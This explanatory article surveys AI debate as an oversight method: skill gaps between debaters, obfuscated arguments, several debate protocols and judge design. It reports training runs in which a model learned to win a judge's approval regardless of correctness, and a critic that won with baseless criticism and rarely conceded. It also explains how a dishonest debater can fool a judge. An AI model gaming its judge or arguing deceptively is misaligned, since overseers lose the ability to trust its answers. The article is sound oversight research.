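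The researchers should rate the debaters on a separate set of questions from those used in the test. Otherwise a lucky run would raise both a debater's rating and its win rate, and the rating gap between debaters would seem to predict results better than it does. They should also rate each debater separately for arguing for correct answers and for wrong ones.

The judge should come from a different model family than any debater and shouldn't help choose the arguments. It should read each debate in both orders, because in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge depended on whether the debater with the correct answer spoke first. Having several judges of different ability read the same transcripts would keep the two gaps separate. The researchers could then see whether a better judge protects a weaker honest debater or, as the additive model implies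 for large gaps, sides with the stronger liar more often.

Honesty training is the hardest factor to control. If a stronger model concedes when it is assigned a wrong answer, the correct answer will appear to win despite a large skill gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their tests with models trained only to be helpful, which would presumably defend false answers more readily. Companies rarely release such models, so AI labs may have to run these tests themselves or help outside researchers do so.

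The judge should be unable to see the source for some questions and able to see everything for others, since skill gaps seem to be smaller when everything is visible. A further comparison could give one copy of a model more attempts at each argument than the other, to test whether extra effort misleads judges as much as greater skill does.

A first answer might not require new debates. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both fitted separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers, so they must have recorded which debater argued for which answer. Splitting the win rates by correctness would replace the bound of 73 percent with the actual figure. It would also give figures for the other 39 matches in Khan's tournament, most of which were close enough that the correct answer may well have won.

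## Designing debates that a weaker honest debater can win

A developer who worries that the stronger debater will win regardless of the truth has several possible remedies. The easiest is to have two copies of the same model debate each other, which removes most of the skill gap.

### Copies of one model, with sides swapped

Two copies of a model can still be unequal in a particular debate. Swapping sides, as Khan and colleagues did, averages out the advantage of an easier answer over many debates, but it doesn't help a copy that has the harder side in a given debate. A model may also attack solutions better than it defends them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) predicts that better models will produce more accurate verdicts only as long as their skill at refuting keeps up with their skill at arguing. Private reasoning can also make the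 copies unequal. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, each player reasoned in private before writing, so the two had the same abilities but not the same information.

Swapping sides could also protect individual verdicts. A developer could run every debate twice, with the debaters switching sides the second time, and accept a verdict only if the judge picks the same answer both times. If the judge picks the same debater both times, that debater's skill probably determined the verdicts, and the developer would discard the question.

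Under the additive model, with a true-side advantage of 200 Elo points, accepted verdicts (those where the judge picks the same answer in both debates) are right 91 percent of the time whatever the skill gap, because the stronger debater's lead helps the true side in one debate exactly as much as it hurts it in the other. A larger gap does reduce the share of questions that get an accepted verdict. That share would be 64 percent with equal debaters, 50 percent with a 200-point gap, and 26 percent with a 400-point gap. It falls below half if and only if the skill gap exceeds the true-side advantage, so a developer could detect a dangerous gap without knowing any of the answers.

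This is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that luck in the two debates is independent and that arguing the true side is an advantage on every question. If a false answer sounds better than the true one, it will win both debates and the developer will accept it.

### When the honest side can't find the flaw

The original argument for debate is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and a long calculation shows this most clearly. Suppose a liar misstates the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks the liar for the state of the calculation halfway through, and the honest debater says which half contains the mistake. They keep halving the disputed part in this way, and after 20 rounds a single step is left, which the judge can check herself. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with little time settle any problem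 that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if the full calculation would take far too long to check.

In the proof, both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater that can't redo the calculation may know that the result is wrong without knowing which half of the calculation contains the error.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported this problem from debates between people, many of them about physics. They had already found ways to counter several other tricks. For example, to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their words, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement. But they had no way to counter *obfuscated arguments*, their term for long arguments for a false conclusion that contain only a few flawed steps, where neither debater knows where the flaws are.

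They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by dividing the possible factors into two ranges and claiming that neither contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but anyone who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number.

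If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random will catch the liar once in 1,000 debates. She can't reject all long arguments either, because a liar could then beat a long honest argument by claiming it must have a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest physics arguments as trees of smaller claims. Each tree already had 20 to 30 claims, and the judge would often have needed to be 99 percent sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

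The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is, so the advantage of arguing the true side can disappear even when the debaters are equally skilled. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. They don't think the factoring trick would work in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They worry more about the physics arguments because those look like honest ones.

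They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument if it is either short enough for the debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it. Two later protocols build on these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol that relies on arguments short enough to check. In the simplest version, the first debater writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The second debater accepts it or marks one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by going through them all. A dishonest opponent has no real error to mark if every step is right.

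The amount of work the honest side must do therefore depends on the length of the argument and not on the opponent. The honest side wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

Most real questions involve judgments on which people disagree, so a second version uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model leaves out one study as badly flawed and states that 75 percent of people would agree. If its opponent objects, the judge asks a group of people, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent. The honest side wins at least 60 percent of the time, and a majority vote over 101 independent repeats would raise that to about 98 percent. A 60 percent win rate is equivalent to a 70-point Elo advantage, which the opponent can't remove however much computing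 power it has.

One condition for this result is that someone can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is far too long to produce. If the length of the human version grew with the cube of the model's, 1,000 steps in the model's reasoning would become a billion in the human version.

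The final answer also can't be too sensitive to the individual judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. If every human judgment shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of people the judge has to ask grows with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. (Proofs like this one don't try to keep such numbers small, so this isn't a forecast of the real cost.)

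The most serious condition for a weaker debater is that it must predict human judgments very accurately. When K is 1, the first debater's stated probability must be within about 0.2 percentage points of the rate the judge finds. An honest debater that is slightly worse at predicting people could lose to a dishonest opponent who spots the error. The protocol protects against an opponent with more computing power, but not against every kind of greater skill. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open what happens when the human judgments are wrong.

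### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies on robust arguments instead. One model, the prover, defends an answer by breaking it into a few smaller claims. The other model, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true, not find a flaw. The prover then picks one claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. They continue until they reach a claim a person can judge. If the prover named the right direction, it gains points in proportion to the estimator's error. Otherwise it loses points.

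A prover can't benefit from a flaw that neither it nor the estimator can locate. Suppose the prover offers ten claims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 points. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point.

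An honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward close to zero, using computing power that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as comparable to the prover's. An honest prover can win against an estimator of any size, but only if it knows whether each of its claims is true and its argument is *stable*.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, so a lower ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10. An estimator that lowers its probability for each step by 10 percentage points could then justify rejecting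 the conclusion entirely, even if it is true.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. This is safe, but it discards some correct answers, especially those that depend on long proofs or other arguments that fail if a single step does.

"Comparable" computing power also understates what the estimator may need. In the proof, each extra claim per round multiplies the estimator's work by about eight, so ten claims would multiply it by about a billion. The estimator's strategy also repeatedly queries the prover's. The guarantee therefore suits two copies of one model much better than an old model arguing against a stronger new one.

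| Protocol and honest role | What the honest side needs | Opponent's computing power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate, either side | Ability to find the flaw at every stage | Unlimited, like the honest side's | Obfuscated arguments |
| Doubly-efficient debate, either side | Time to write or check every step | Unlimited | Some arguments are too long to write out |
| Prover-estimator debate, prover | Answers to all of its own claims | Unlimited | Unstable arguments lose |
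| Prover-estimator debate, estimator | More computing power than the prover | Limited | Cost rises steeply with the number of claims |

A July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability. The theorem shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training will produce one. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of the protocol with language models and tested it on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still had problems with the models' incentives.

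### Helping the judge

Verified quotations limit what any liar can do, because even a skilled debater can't produce a verified quotation of a sentence that isn't in the story. Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need something similar, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. But debate then works only where such evidence exists, and much of a model's knowledge has no source to quote. Quotations are also little help to an honest debater that picks the wrong ones.

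A judge can also decline to decide when unsure. The people who judged Khan's debates reported their confidence in each answer. Dropping every judgment below 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy from 88 to 94 percent. Those figures imply that about 77 percent of the dropped judgments were still right.

But the debaters in that trial were equally skilled. A much stronger liar could presumably leave the judge confident as well as wrong, so abstention may fail when the skill gap is large. Discarding questions on which the judge sides with the same debater whichever answer that debater defends seems safer, because it doesn't depend on how sure she feels. Abstention also means that, during training, a debater with a losing case can try to confuse the judge into a draw. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than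 training without a critic.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models at judging whether answers were correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, and the best single judge 89.55 percent. Using three judges instead of one would reduce the variance of the error by two-thirds if their errors were unrelated, but by only 13 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Correlated errors may explain why voting helped the human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments but not the AI judges.

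Taking a majority vote of several independent judges makes matters worse if the liar can fool each judge more than half the time. For example, a liar that fools each of three judges 60 percent of the time will fool the majority about 65 percent of the time.

### Keeping the critic under control in training

A debate that starts balanced may not stay balanced once the debaters learn from the verdicts. The best evidence so far comes from a 2026 experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to win the judge's approval in ways unrelated to correctness. When the model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

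Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training without debate and training on true answers. That estimate is rough because the 77.3 comes from a single training run. It is more useful that accuracy stayed near its peak with debate. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that gets worse with further training is dangerous to use.

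The critic dominated the early runs because its critiques grew longer and the judge favored long responses. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words fixed this, though they also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions wasn't enough to keep it honest. It received a reward only when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

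Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which the solver also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless criticism and the judge became less reliable during training. Kenton and colleagues emphasize that Wells and others used easier problems, which the model had largely mastered before training. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their own critic also came to dominate on harder problems until they limited its word count. In both experiments, the critic had an incentive to attack every solution, right or wrong.

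A solver can improve even while the critic is misleading the judge, because it only needs to win more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the critic is 400 points stronger and the true side is worth 200 points. A correct solution then wins 24 percent of the time and an incorrect one 3 percent, so the solver still wins about eight times as often when it is right. But anyone who relied on the verdicts themselves would reject about three-quarters of the correct solutions. A skill gap that would be disastrous in court may therefore be tolerable in training, as long as the solver doesn't find a trick that works equally well for wrong answers.

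A critic that can identify the correct answer may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn from or too hard to change. A better judge might therefore help a weaker honest debater more than further training would.

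The debate runs also needed more training steps to reach their peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and partly because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable. A ready-made critic that didn't learn along with the solver is simpler to use, but it did no better than no critic.

### Checking whether two debaters are too unequal

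A developer can test a pair of debaters in advance on a few hundred questions that have known answers and resemble the real ones.

1. Have each debater argue both sides of every question, with the same word limit and number of attempts. Set aside debates in which the debater with the wrong answer concedes.
2. Find the weaker debater's win rate when it has the correct answer. Below 50 percent, the pair is too unequal for anyone to rely on the verdicts. Where mistakes are costly, the minimum should be far higher.
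3. Count how often the judge picks the same answer after the swap. If she picks the same debater more often, skill is probably outweighing truth. This check also works on real questions with unknown answers.
4. Ask the weaker debater, outside the debate, which answer is right and where the opposing argument fails. If it knows the answer but can't find the flaw, the argument may be an obfuscated one, and a more skilled debater might not find the flaw either.
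5. If one model acts as a critic that is free to agree, apply Elasky and colleagues' test of whether it spots errors better than the judge and whether the judge checks what it says.
6. During training, match each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, as Kenton and colleagues did. A steady win rate between the current versions can hide the fact that both are still changing. If one side starts winning nearly every debate, limit what it can do before training any further.
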